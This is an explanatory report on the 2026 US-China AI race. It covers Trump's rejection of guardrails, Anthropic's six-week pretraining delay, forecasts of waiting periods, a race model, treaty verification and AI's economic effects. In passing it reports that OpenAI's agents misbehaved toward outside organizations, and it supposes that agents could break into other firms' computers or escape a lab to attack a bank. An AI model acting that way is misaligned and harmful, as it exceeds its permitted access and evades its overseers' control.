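China has imposed much heavier rules on releases. Since 2023, Chinese developers have had to register their models and test them extensively before offering them to the public. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reports that some companies initially waited several months for approval and others gave up on generative AI. Over the following years, China's best labs largely caught up with their American competitors.

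Sheehan does not think the rules caused this, and considers talent, capital and computing power more important. The comparison is also imperfect because a follower, unlike a leader, can copy others while it waits for a regulator. But the comparison is still strong evidence against the idea that mandatory testing before release must ruin a country's AI industry.

American labs also face delays when they hurry. OpenAI lost weeks to months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, according to Parrack, and has had to notify more than 100 organizations about misbehavior by its agents. He suggests that a steadier pace might prevent enough of these setbacks to be just as fast overall. This is possible, but nobody has shown that slower development would have prevented these failures. It would be safer to say that a guardrail slows a lab by the delay it causes minus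 any delay it prevents.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay *pretraining* its next model, the long first stage of training in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, reports a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic also adopted a version of the waiting period that Amodei wants in law. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research on improving future ones.

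The AI Futures Project has a computer model of AI progress that can estimate the effects of such measures. It simulates a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up research and faster research produces better AI. The forecasters run it with and without a measure, compare when AI reaches various milestones, and report the median difference across a wide range of possible futures. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

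| Measure | Lifland's median estimate | Gould and Bostock's estimate for superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay, once | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later | Not estimated |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research: about 2 weeks; nearly all white-collar work: about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-to-90-day wait | Full automation of AI research: about 2 months; nearly all white-collar work: 3.5–5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

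A six-week delay sets Anthropic back two or three days because the company has stopped only one activity. Its researchers can keep running smaller experiments and improving their methods, so the training run that starts in January should benefit from what they learn in the meantime. A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every new model and the delays add up. But each wait sets progress back by less than its full length, since research continues with the best model already in use, which Gould and Bostock describe as only slightly behind.

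These figures are rough. Lifland thinks the estimate of two to three days is slightly too low. The figures for a 60-to-90-day wait generously assume that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to an AI model. Gould and Bostock's results are not an independent check, because they come from the same model. The forecasts behind that model can also change quickly. Until the autumn, the most bullish of the forecasters gave AI an even chance of fully automating AI research before 2029, but in November all of them thought it would probably happen in 2027.

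If the estimate is even roughly right, Anthropic's pretraining delay would barely reduce the US lead over China, since three days is about 1% of eight months. It would also add very little time for safety. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, had compared Amodei's September plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he concludes that he should have written 85 instead of 50.

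A 60-day wait imposed by law would delay superintelligence by about four months. If Chinese labs faced no similar delay, that would halve an eight-month lead, and it would put the United States behind if its lead were only three months. Trump's premise is largely correct about this kind of rule. A limit on pace gives people more time only by making powerful AI arrive later, so each month of delay shortens the lead by a month if China keeps going. But tests and incident reports can reveal a dangerous model without slowing research on a safe one.

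### Does winning make AI safer?

Trump also suggested that winning the race would help with the risks. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a simple mathematical model of an AI race that helps test this idea.

In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its speed is its skill minus s, and the fastest team wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, which every team values at 0. A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, a team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

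Suppose two teams know each other's skill and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it by choosing slightly less than s − Δ, for a payoff of about s − Δ. If the follower accepts defeat, its payoff is s(1 − e). The follower will therefore overtake whenever s is greater than Δ/e, so the most safety the leader can choose without being overtaken is Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1.

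With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity, for example, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.4, the chance of disaster drops to 50%. If enmity is 0.2 or lower, the leader can choose complete safety. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that adding more teams can increase the danger. More surprisingly, better information about one another's skill can also increase it, because teams that know the race is close realize that cutting corners could decide it.

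The model partly supports Trump, since a larger lead allows a safer victory. That is a reason to protect the lead with export controls and better security. But a larger lead makes victory safer only if the leader uses it to take precautions. In the model, a leader that took no precautions would win by a wider margin and cause a disaster every time.

The intensity of the rivalry also matters, which makes talk of total victory look unwise. If American officials convince Beijing that whoever loses the AI race loses everything, China has more reason to take risks to catch up, which leaves the United States less room to be careful. Bauschard raises the related danger that an overwhelming American lead could provoke China to act while it believes it still can.

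The model is simpler than the real race. It has a single finish line, and everyone in it knows exactly how much safety each precaution adds. Precautions always slow developers down in the model, although in practice a well-controlled AI system may be more useful to the researchers who work with it. The model also leaves out theft, copying, and governments that could pass laws or sign treaties. A supporter of Trump could object that the winner might race to the front and only then slow down to be careful. That would work if the dangerous steps came after the race, but the labs most fear the steps they would take to win it.

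In the model, each team is a single decision-maker, but the United States has several labs that compete with one another as well as with China. Anthropic may be eight months ahead of its closest Chinese rival and only a few weeks ahead of OpenAI. If so, it can delay its work for precautions by a few weeks at most before OpenAI catches up, however large the national lead over China is. A rule that bound every American lab would let them use some of that national lead for safety without losing ground to one another.

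## Does China restrain its own AI, and could the two countries agree on limits?

If the United States limited the pace of its AI development, it would lose its lead in capability only if China kept going at full speed. Trump assumed that China would. On September 14 he wrote, as evidence, that Xi Jinping had "just announced" a policy of not obstructing AI at all.

### What did Xi announce?

Stan pointed out the next day that Trump did not say where Xi had made this announcement. Xi had spent the weekend in New Delhi at a summit of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India and China. In his speech that Sunday, published by the state news agency Xinhua (Xi, 2026), he urged developing countries to "work faster to evolve a consensus-based global AI governance framework." He also promised that China would start an open-source AI community for BRICS members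 and help them develop and use large language models.

The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026* (2026) summarizes Xi's two days in India. The summary also mentions the open-source community, but it contains nothing like a promise to leave AI alone. No public statement by Xi matching Trump's claim has turned up. Trump may have had the open-source offer in mind, or something Xi told him privately.

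A weaker version of the claim would be true. In that speech, Xi asked for shared rules on AI but did not propose that anyone, including China, develop it more slowly.

### What do China's rules restrict?

China has more than half a dozen binding national regulations on AI, which Sheehan calls the most extensive and burdensome in the world. The first, from 2021 onward, covered the algorithms that choose what people see in their feeds, then *deepfakes*, which are realistic fake images, audio and video.

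The regulation with the largest effect dates from 2023 and covers *generative AI*, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content. It requires the registration and testing that held up some Chinese companies for months. Developers have to ask their model thousands of questions on sensitive subjects, from "incitement to subvert state power" to age discrimination, and the model must give an answer the government considers correct at least 90% of the time. Developers also have to screen their training data. Sheehan writes that the regulation's main purpose was to stop public chatbots from producing content that Chinese censors forbid.

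Since September 2025, China has required companies to label AI-generated content with both a visible mark and a hidden one in the file's metadata. The government has also begun to address psychological harm to users and the loss of jobs to AI.

These rules have little to do with how capable a model may become. The 2023 *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* apply to services offered to the public in China and exempt companies and research institutes that develop the technology without offering it to the public. A Chinese lab can therefore train the largest model its chips allow, and use it for research, before it has to satisfy the censors. Screening training data takes some work, but a model can become good at writing code without banned political texts.

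None of the rules Sheehan describes is aimed at the dangers that worry Amodei, such as a swarm of agents breaking into other companies' computers. China's main document on such risks is its AI Safety Governance Framework, and the government released version 3.0 on September 14, the day of Trump's post. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 15, 2026* (2026) describes an updated classification of risks, with recommendations for technical countermeasures and governance, which a lab can ignore at less risk than it would face for failing a mandatory test.

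Recommendations could become requirements fairly quickly, though. Chinese regulators prefer a series of narrow rules to one comprehensive law, and each new rule reuses tools from the earlier ones. Sheehan adds that regulators have learned a lot about the technology from years of meetings with companies. If Beijing decided to restrict agents or very large training runs, it would already have a registry of models, a testing procedure and officials who know the labs.

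China restricts what a public chatbot may say and do, so Trump was wrong to suggest that AI faces no obstacles there. But he was right on the narrower point that matters for his argument, because China's rules do not limit how fast Chinese labs may improve their models.

### Whom was Beijing answering?

At the September 14 press conference, Reuters asked the spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, about the calls from Amodei, Altman and Musk to slow down, and about Amodei's argument that a Chinese advantage would endanger American security. Guo answered that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance of AI. Dunya News reported this as a rejection of Trump's view of the debate, but Guo was responding to Amodei, as ABC News correctly reported in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

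Beijing's first response to an American proposal for slowing down was hostile. That is not surprising, because Amodei had combined the proposal with a request for tighter export controls. The response is therefore weak evidence of how China would receive an offer without that request.

Bloomberg asked the ministry to clarify, and on September 15 Guo was milder. He said that because AI was developing at "an incredible speed," it was important to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control." He also said that China gives development and security equal emphasis. His warning about the danger is close to Amodei's, though Guo did not offer to slow AI development.

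Chinese state media responded to Trump directly. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), published in the Communist Party-owned newspaper *Global Times*, cites his remark about leading China. Chen asks whether crowning a winner would make the shared risks disappear and answers, "Clearly, it would not." This is a fair reply to Trump's suggestion that winning would help with the risks, though it also suits China, which is in second place.

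### What the two governments put in writing

Trump and Xi had already discussed AI in Beijing in mid-May 2026, on what Fudan University (2026) calls the first visit to China by an American president in nine years. They agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to People's Daily Online's *AI for good* (2026). *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) reports that nothing was signed.

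In July, US and Chinese officials were planning to hold talks on AI before Xi's visit to Washington in September. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) describes them as the first of their kind under Trump's administration. Joe Biden's officials held one such meeting with their Chinese counterparts, in Geneva in May 2024.

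Xi visited the United States from September 23 to 25. On the day of the main meeting, Trump posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is." The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) interpreted the post to mean that he still opposed guardrails. Xi said at the White House that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI "always under human control."

The visit produced a thin written agreement on AI. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh. The two sides agreed to set up an AI Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and to hold the next exchange in November. They also agreed to establish a communication channel for AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed the channel.

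Exchanging views commits the two countries only to attending the talks. The channel could be more useful. If AI agents escaped from an American lab and attacked a Chinese bank, Beijing might think the US government had ordered the attack, and a quick call could prevent retaliation. But Xinhua's list does not define an incident or give a date for opening the channel. Either side could also refuse to answer, as China's defense minister did in February 2023 when he declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

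CBS News reported that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating. Jeffrey Prescott wrote in a Carnegie Endowment commentary that the summit might be remembered as "a fatal blunder" at which both governments and the AI industry chose ceremony over action.

The two governments used different names for the technology. The White House said that the leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence, and Axios used the new term in the headline *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Xinhua's list uses "AI" throughout. When a reporter asked about the change, the foreign ministry said that China "respects" the American wording, but did not adopt it (Zhao, *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问*, 2026). Researchers normally use *superintelligence* only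 for systems far more capable than any human.

On September 26, as both governments were announcing these results, Trump told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes." He also opposed working with China. "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot," he said, as quoted in Al Jazeera's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." Two days later, Guo said China was willing to keep communicating with the United States about AI, according to CGTN's *China says it is willing to maintain communication with US on AI* (2026).

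Trump repeated his refusal at the start of October. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that he also announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six large American technology companies.

### What they only said

The two presidents met again in November at the annual summit of Asia-Pacific leaders, which China hosted in Shenzhen. This time Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails," according to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), though he gave no details. In *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (News Made Clear, 2026), the claim that both men want to cooperate on safety rules also comes from Trump's own account of the talks. The Chinese account repeated Xi's phrase from September about keeping AI under human control.

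Bessent, the treasury secretary, said more specifically that the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that this agreement does not appear in any written statement released after the talks.

Biden and Xi had made a narrower commitment in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House published that commitment. Bessent's version would cover much more, but without a text it is unclear what being "involved" requires. It could mean that an officer approves every target, or only that an officer switches the system on.

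### Did Trump change his mind?

Between early October and late November, Trump went from rejecting cooperation with China on AI safety to announcing joint guardrails. He may have changed his mind. The midterm elections in between had gone badly for him, and AI had been a campaign issue. But three days after the vote he was still praising the riches AI would bring, and he has not said he was wrong about the dangers.

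Trump appears to object to mutual limits on AI as well as one-sided ones. His position would be coherent if he objected only to one-sided limits, since a mutual limit would slow China too. But in September he turned down cooperation with China because America was ahead, and that reason also applies to mutual limits. By "integrate" he might have meant sharing technology, in which case he could have been open to joint limits, but in October he specifically rejected working together on safety.

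The simplest explanation is that nothing in these talks would slow down an American lab. Trump can agree to a dialogue, an incident channel and a human role in military decisions, and still refuse every limit on the pace of development that Amodei asked for. "Joint guardrails" might mean more than that, but Trump would have to specify them.

The talks conflict with Trump's claim that the dangers are a hoax, because a government that sets up a channel for AI incidents evidently expects some. They also conflict with his claim that a strong president is the only guardrail AI needs, unless he thinks a strong president in each country is enough.

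### What would each country give up?

The argument for mutual limits starts from a danger both countries share. If a developer loses control of a powerful system, the damage will not stop at the border. Agents from California could shut down a Chinese hospital's computers just as agents from Hangzhou could. Superville and Tang report that Coxon hoped Chinese developers, who face the same problems, would conclude that they had to proceed "in a measured manner." He thought it "should be easy to cooperate" on slowing down. Without cooperation, he warned, America would be in the same dangerous race with China that its companies were already in with each other.

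Coxon is probably right that some Chinese researchers share his fears, and Guo's September 15 answer shows that the government at least takes the possibility seriously. But "easy" is much too optimistic, because two countries that both want to slow down can still disagree about where each should stop.

Suppose the American lead in publicly released models is eight months, and both countries agree not to go beyond the level of today's best American models. American labs would have to stop at once, while Chinese labs could continue for eight months until they caught up. If both countries instead stopped where they are, China would remain behind for as long as the agreement lasted. If both halved their pace, the gap in capability would stay the same, and China would need 16 months instead of eight to reach today's American level. China would therefore prefer the shared ceiling, and the United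 States would prefer a freeze or a slowdown, since either would preserve its lead.

China would also have little reason to accept permanent second place without something in return. The obvious offer is access to American chips. But more chips would help China catch up if the agreement collapsed, and Amodei wants to tighten export controls while seeking a deal. The administration tightened them in November, the month of the Shenzhen talks, with its rule on rented chips.

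A bargain is still possible. A country that expects to lose the race should prefer a tie, so if the chip shortage does delay China's next models, a shared limit will appeal more to China in 2027. It will appeal less to the United States, which would be giving up a larger lead. Each country wants an agreement most when it expects to fall behind, so the best time for one may be when neither is sure who is winning.

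### Could either side catch the other cheating?

A government will keep to an agreement if it expects to lose by cheating. Let p be the chance that the other side detects a secret program in time, G the gain from cheating successfully, and L the loss from being caught, such as new sanctions and a rival that resumes at full speed. The government expects to lose when pL > (1 − p)G, or p > G/(G + L). If the gain and the loss are equal, the chance of detection has to be above 50%. If the gain is nine times the loss, it has to be above 90%. Talk of "whoever wins AI wins" therefore makes an agreement harder to enforce, because governments that believe this will put an enormous value on G.

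Inspectors would also have to find violations quickly. If the United States stopped training and China secretly continued, China would gain a month for every month the training went undetected. If the American lead is three to eight months, an inspection system that took six months to find a hidden training run might find it too late.

Large training runs are hard to hide completely because they need tens of thousands of chips, cooling equipment and a great deal of electricity. Cottier and Bye estimated the computing power of Huawei's Horinger campus without Huawei's help, but the top of their range was about four times the bottom. Photographs of a data center's roof also can't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

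For that, inspectors would need access to the computers. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes one method. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was working on. The owner would keep records of its training runs, and inspectors would check whether the recorded runs could have produced the snapshots. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could stockpile chips secretly. Such a system could confirm that a lab was not training anything above an agreed size, in principle without revealing the model to the inspectors.

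Verifying an agreement through chip inspections would require a good deal of trust. The United States would have to let foreign inspectors check chips in the data centers of OpenAI and Anthropic, and China would have to do the same for Huawei's. In 2025 Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about its H20 chip, partly because of reports that the company's chips could be tracked and shut down remotely. A chip that keeps records for foreign inspectors would probably worry them at least as much.

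Other kinds of progress would be nearly impossible to inspect. A lab can improve its methods through small experiments on ordinary numbers of chips, or distill a rival's model, and neither would look unusual from outside. Biological weapons were similarly easy to hide. The 1972 convention banning them had no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then ran a large secret program for years. Missiles were easier to limit because silos are big and inspectors could count what was in them. Training a frontier model is harder to hide than research on better algorithms, much as a missile silo is harder to hide than a biological laboratory.

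Each country saw the other as the problem, according to an Associated Press story published a week before the September summit, PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026). On September 8, the US cyber defense agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese labs of stealing the capabilities of American models, calling this the core of their strategies. The Chinese Foreign Ministry responded in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on September 9, 2026* (2026), telling Washington to stop "leveling false allegations to smear China" and, in the next sentence, calling for more cooperation.

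Asia Times (2026) reported that in July some Chinese commentators argued that Washington wanted talks only because it feared China was getting ahead. China had just signed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai. The same commentators expected the United States to tighten its controls whatever happened in the talks. Many Americans, in turn, suspect that China would use a pause to catch up.

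The two countries are more likely to reach agreements that require less of them. A country loses nothing in the AI race by warning its rival about an escaped agent, or by refusing to let its chatbots help terrorists make a virus. It would want to do both even if the other side cheated, so an agreement on either would not depend much on inspection. But a mutual limit on the pace of frontier training would need inspectors, a way to track chips and an agreement about who ends up ahead. The two governments had not publicly begun to negotiate any of these by early December.

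## How much does the US economy depend on AI, and would guardrails harm it?

Trump has a reason to refuse guardrails apart from competition with China. He credits AI and data centers with American prosperity, and his "Golden Goose" argument is that the country is living off an investment boom that restrictions would end. Investment is in fact booming. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected in October to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*. They spent more than $210 billion of that in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. The annual total is nearly three times the level of two years before, according to Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*.

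That sum equals more than 2% of what the United States produces in a year, but it is a poor measure of what AI adds to the American economy. Some of the money pays for Amazon's warehouses, and some goes abroad. But three Federal Reserve economists point out in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) that these companies increasingly lease data centers, so their own capital spending could understate the boom.

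The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The bureau had first estimated 3.4%. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) attributes the revision to consumer spending and to business investment driven by AI and software. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that, in the first estimate, investment in computers and related equipment grew at a rate of 37.4% while home building shrank.

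### Why do the estimates run from zero to 92%?

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the sum of consumer spending, investment, government spending and exports, minus imports. Suppose an American company spends $100 million on servers, and $70 million of that goes to factories in Taiwan. The purchase adds $100 million to investment, statisticians subtract $70 million as imports, and GDP rises by $30 million. They subtract the imports because the investment figure includes them, while GDP covers only what a country produces itself. The subtraction doesn't mean that imports make the country poorer.

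The United States imports most of its AI hardware, so subtracting imports greatly reduces AI spending's measured contribution to growth. In the last quarter of 2025, AI spending added about 0.75 percentage points to growth before subtracting imports and only 0.14 points after, according to Fed economists' estimates in Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). In the first quarter of 2026, it added 0.73 points after subtracting imports, about a third of that quarter's growth.

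Estimates of AI's contribution to US economic growth depend on what counts as AI investment. In *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, James Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, first counts software, data center construction and all information processing equipment, which includes photocopiers and medical instruments. Together these account for half of the growth in the year to the second quarter of 2026. Computers and software alone account for 44%, or 36% after subtracting net imports of computers and chips. Knightley settles on about a third because some of those computers are ordinary office machines.

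Other economists' estimates are much more extreme. Gizmodo quotes Jason Furman of Harvard, who attributed 92% of growth in the first half of 2025 to information processing equipment and software, a figure that includes imported equipment. It also quotes Jan Hatzius of Goldman Sachs, who thought AI investment had contributed "basically zero" to growth that year. In Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), Menzie Chinn calculates that AI-related investment and AI-related imports roughly cancelled out in the third quarter of 2026.

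| Estimate | Period | Subtracts imports? | AI's contribution to growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furman, in Gizmodo | First half of 2025 | No | 92% of the total |
| Hatzius, in Gizmodo | 2025 | Yes | "Basically zero" |
| Fed economists, in Axios | Fourth quarter of 2025 | Yes | 0.14 points |
| Fed economists, in Axios | First quarter of 2026 | Yes | 0.73 points |
| Knightley, broadest definition | Year to second quarter of 2026 | No | 50% of the total |
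| Knightley, narrowest definition | Year to second quarter of 2026 | Yes | 36% of the total |
| Chinn, in Econbrowser | Third quarter of 2026 | Yes | About zero |

AI's share of growth is also misleading when growth is low. The economy grew at a rate of only 0.2% in the last quarter of 2025, so AI's contribution of 0.14 percentage points made up about 70% of growth. AI contributed five times as much in the following quarter, but this was a much smaller share of growth. Quarterly figures also fluctuate with the timing of shipments, so Knightley's figure of a third is a better guide to 2026 than Chinn's figure of zero.

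### What would companies have built instead?

All of these figures attribute to AI the money companies spent on it, but without AI some of that money would have been spent on something else. Epoch AI allows for this by projecting forward the share of GDP that went to computers from 2015 to 2022 and counting only the spending above that trend as AI. This excludes ordinary office computers fairly well, but Soto and colleagues warn that the method becomes less reliable with time, as other changes affect what spending would have been without AI.

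The trend also leaves out investment that AI displaced. Dean Baker, an economist who calls the boom a bubble, argues in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (2026) that data centers take construction workers and chips from other businesses. He notes that computer prices rose at a 13.1% rate in the third quarter and that investment in structures other than data centers has been falling since the start of 2025. Knightley reports that business investment outside technology shrank year on year for six quarters in a row.

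Not all of that weakness is due to AI. High mortgage rates have hurt home building, deportations have reduced the supply of construction workers, and subsidies for chip factories have run out. If AI spending stopped, some of the workers and money would gradually move elsewhere. AI's contribution is therefore probably somewhat less than a third of recent growth, which is still remarkable for one technology.

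AI also raises consumer spending by making shareholders richer. Knightley estimates that households spend about 1.5 cents of each additional dollar of financial wealth. Their financial assets have grown by $33 trillion since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, which gives roughly $500 billion of extra spending in total, or about $144 billion a year (0.44% of GDP). This overstates AI's effect, because it attributes the entire increase in wealth to AI.

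### How much would a fall in AI investment cost?

Investment adds to growth only when it increases. If the four companies spent $730 billion again in 2027, AI investment would contribute nothing to growth that year, even though data centers under construction would still employ people. It would subtract from growth only if spending fell.

Suppose a guardrail cut spending by 20%, or about $146 billion. If all of that money would have been spent in the United States, half of it on imports, American production would fall by $73 billion, or around 0.2% of GDP. Falling share prices would add to this. If consumer spending fell with wealth at the same rate as Knightley thinks it rose, a $5 trillion loss of household wealth would reduce it by about $22 billion a year. These losses would hurt but would not bankrupt the country. A sudden collapse would be worse because lenders and suppliers would fail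 too, but that could happen without any new rules if AI revenue disappoints investors.

### A data center in Hamina

Trump also promised that data centers would bring jobs and wealth to the places that accept them. Google's campus in Hamina, Finland, is a well-documented case, and Trump complained about Google's plans in Finland. Google had already invested €3.5 billion in Hamina when it announced an expansion of about €1 billion in 2024.

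In a study cited in Business Finland's *Google announced an expansion of its Hamina data center*, the consulting firm Deloitte projected an average of 1,900 direct construction jobs a year for two years. The expansion would add 100 permanent jobs to the 400 already on the campus, or one for about every €10 million invested. The two years of construction would involve as much labor as the 100 new permanent employees would do in 38 years.

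Deloitte also counted 1,650 jobs a year at suppliers and 640 that depend on what all these workers spend. These jobs are a real benefit, but not necessarily to Hamina, because a supplier may be anywhere in the country.

Virginia has more data centers than any other state. Its legislature's audit commission reported in 2024 that a typical one employs about 50 people full time, after a construction phase with up to about 1,500 workers on site. Electricians can find steady work for years in a region that keeps building data centers, but a town that gets a single campus has about two years of construction work and then a few dozen jobs, many of them well paid.

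### Taxes, electricity and water

Tax revenue is the best part of Trump's case that data centers benefit local communities. A data center contains expensive equipment that a county can tax, and it adds no students to the county's schools. The Virginia auditors found that the industry supplied between less than 1% and 31% of local revenue in five localities with established data center markets, so the benefit depends heavily on how much a locality has built and its tax rates.

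States often give some of this money back. Virginia exempts data center equipment from its sales tax, which cost it about $928 million in fiscal 2023. The state gains nothing from the exemption if a company would have built there anyway, but if the company would otherwise have gone to Ohio, Virginia gains whatever taxes it still collects. Companies rarely reveal which is true while they are negotiating.

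Data centers can raise electricity bills well beyond the county that collects their taxes. PJM, which runs the power grid for all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C., holds auctions to secure enough generating capacity. Its independent monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion cost of the July 2024 auction to existing and expected data centers. Utilities pass such costs on to customers, including people in towns without data centers. The Virginia auditors expected new demand to add $14 to $37 a month, before inflation, to the bill of a typical household served by the state's largest utility by 2040.

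A regulator can prevent part of this by making data centers pay for the power lines and plants they need. That requirement would be a restriction in Trump's sense, since it makes building more expensive, but it would also remove one of the main reasons people object.

On average, data centers' water use is a smaller problem than the debate suggests. Most Virginia data centers use no more water than a large office building, though a few use far more. Water use depends heavily on climate and cooling method. A data center in Hamina, Finland, cools its servers with seawater, which isn't an option for a town in the Arizona desert.

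### Did American permits drive Google to Finland?

Google announced on September 9 that it would invest at least €13 billion at four Finnish sites in 2027 and 2028. Trump blamed difficult American permits for Google's plan to build in Finland. Stan (2026) notes in *‘I am the Hoax Buster’* that Trump cited no Google statement to support this.

Google's announcement, *Google Deepens Commitment to Finland* (2026), presents the plan as an extension of more than 15 years in the country. On its page about Hamina, Google lists a skilled workforce, a paper mill it could convert and the right energy infrastructure. According to Techzine's *Google to invest €13B in Finnish AI infrastructure*, Google worked with the national grid operator and a government agency to choose the newer locations, which would need less investment in the grid. Finland also has a cold climate and plenty of low-carbon electricity.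 None of these explanations mentions American permits.

Google is not leaving the United States. Its Finnish plan comes to roughly $7.5 billion a year, less than 4% of the $195 billion to $205 billion that its parent company, Alphabet, expected to invest worldwide in 2026. Microsoft and TikTok are also building in Finland. *Meet the data center capital of Europe* (Hong, 2026) puts the three companies' commitments there at more than $30.2 billion.

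Trump may still have a point about permits in general. Google needs the president's goodwill, so it probably wouldn't blame his country in a press release, and it could have complained to him privately. But building in Europe isn't easy either. *Google will invest €13bn in four Finnish data centre sites* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Denmark has paused new grid connections and that Google is supporting a nuclear plant and new wind farms to secure power in Finland.

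Google's promises to Finland resemble Trump's to American towns. Stanciuc reports a figure of 7,000 continuing jobs. At Hamina's rate of one permanent job per €10 million, Google's €13 billion would produce 1,300, so the 7,000 probably includes many jobs outside the data centers. Google also expects the construction to add €3.6 billion a year to Finland's GDP. That is a little over half of what it plans to spend each year, presumably because Finland will import the chips too.

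### The opposition Trump was answering

New York state legislators introduced a bill in February 2026 to stop permits for new data centers for at least three years, to allow time to study the effects on the environment and electricity bills. A moratorium is far more restrictive than a rule about who pays for power lines, because it stops good projects along with bad ones. It appeals to people who don't trust their state to regulate the industry once construction has begun.

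Polls show that this distrust is widespread. The 61% in the Annenberg poll who opposed a data center in their own community included many Republicans, and Gallup found even more opposition. In a Pew Research Center survey that Herrington cites, more Americans thought data centers were bad than good for the environment, home energy costs and the quality of life nearby. But such polls measure what people want near their homes, and someone can oppose a data center down the road while being happy with one in another state.

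Trump told these people that they would be poor without data centers, but many of them have gained little from the boom. According to Knightley, the top 20% of households by income hold 72% of the country's wealth and the bottom 60% hold 15%, so most of the gains in technology shares have gone to the top 20%. Employers have also cited AI as a reason for 112,713 announced job cuts, though citing AI can be a way to please investors.

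### What happened to share prices on September 14?

Monday, September 14, was investors' first full trading day to react to Amodei's essay. Nvidia fell 3.4%, and Roytburg reports that other chipmakers also lost more than 3%. But Meta and Alphabet rose, and cybersecurity companies such as CrowdStrike gained 15% or more.

Nvidia's 3.4% fall is decent evidence that investors thought a slowdown had become more likely and would reduce spending on chips. It is weak evidence about the cost of a slowdown, because a share price reflects both the size of a possible loss and its probability. The fall could mean that investors thought the chance of a slowdown had risen by 10 percentage points and expected one to cut Nvidia's value by 34%, or that they thought the chance had risen by 50 points and expected a cut of about 7%. Trump's refusals on Sunday and Monday make the fall harder to interpret, since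 they made a slowdown less likely while the companies' requests made it more likely.

The gains at Meta and Alphabet suggest that investors did not expect guardrails to ruin the whole industry. A company that buys chips may benefit if its rivals agree to buy fewer, because they can all keep more cash. Shares in security companies may have risen because investors expected either more attacks or laws requiring better defenses. Anthropic, which the rules would bind directly, had no market price because its shares were not yet publicly traded.

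Ordinary business news can cause share price falls much larger than 3.4%. Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Alphabet fell almost 13% on October 29, losing $500 billion in market value, after disappointing results. Amazon fell about 7% after its own report, which came after heavy AI spending had pushed its free cash flow to minus $42.4 billion over the past year. Even a large fall would reflect only what shareholders expected to lose, and would leave out anyone a guardrail might protect.

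### Which guardrails would cut investment?

Rules on disclosure and testing would hardly affect construction. After California's frontier AI law took effect in January 2026, the four big spenders still raised their combined spending plans for the year from about $640 billion to more than $720 billion.

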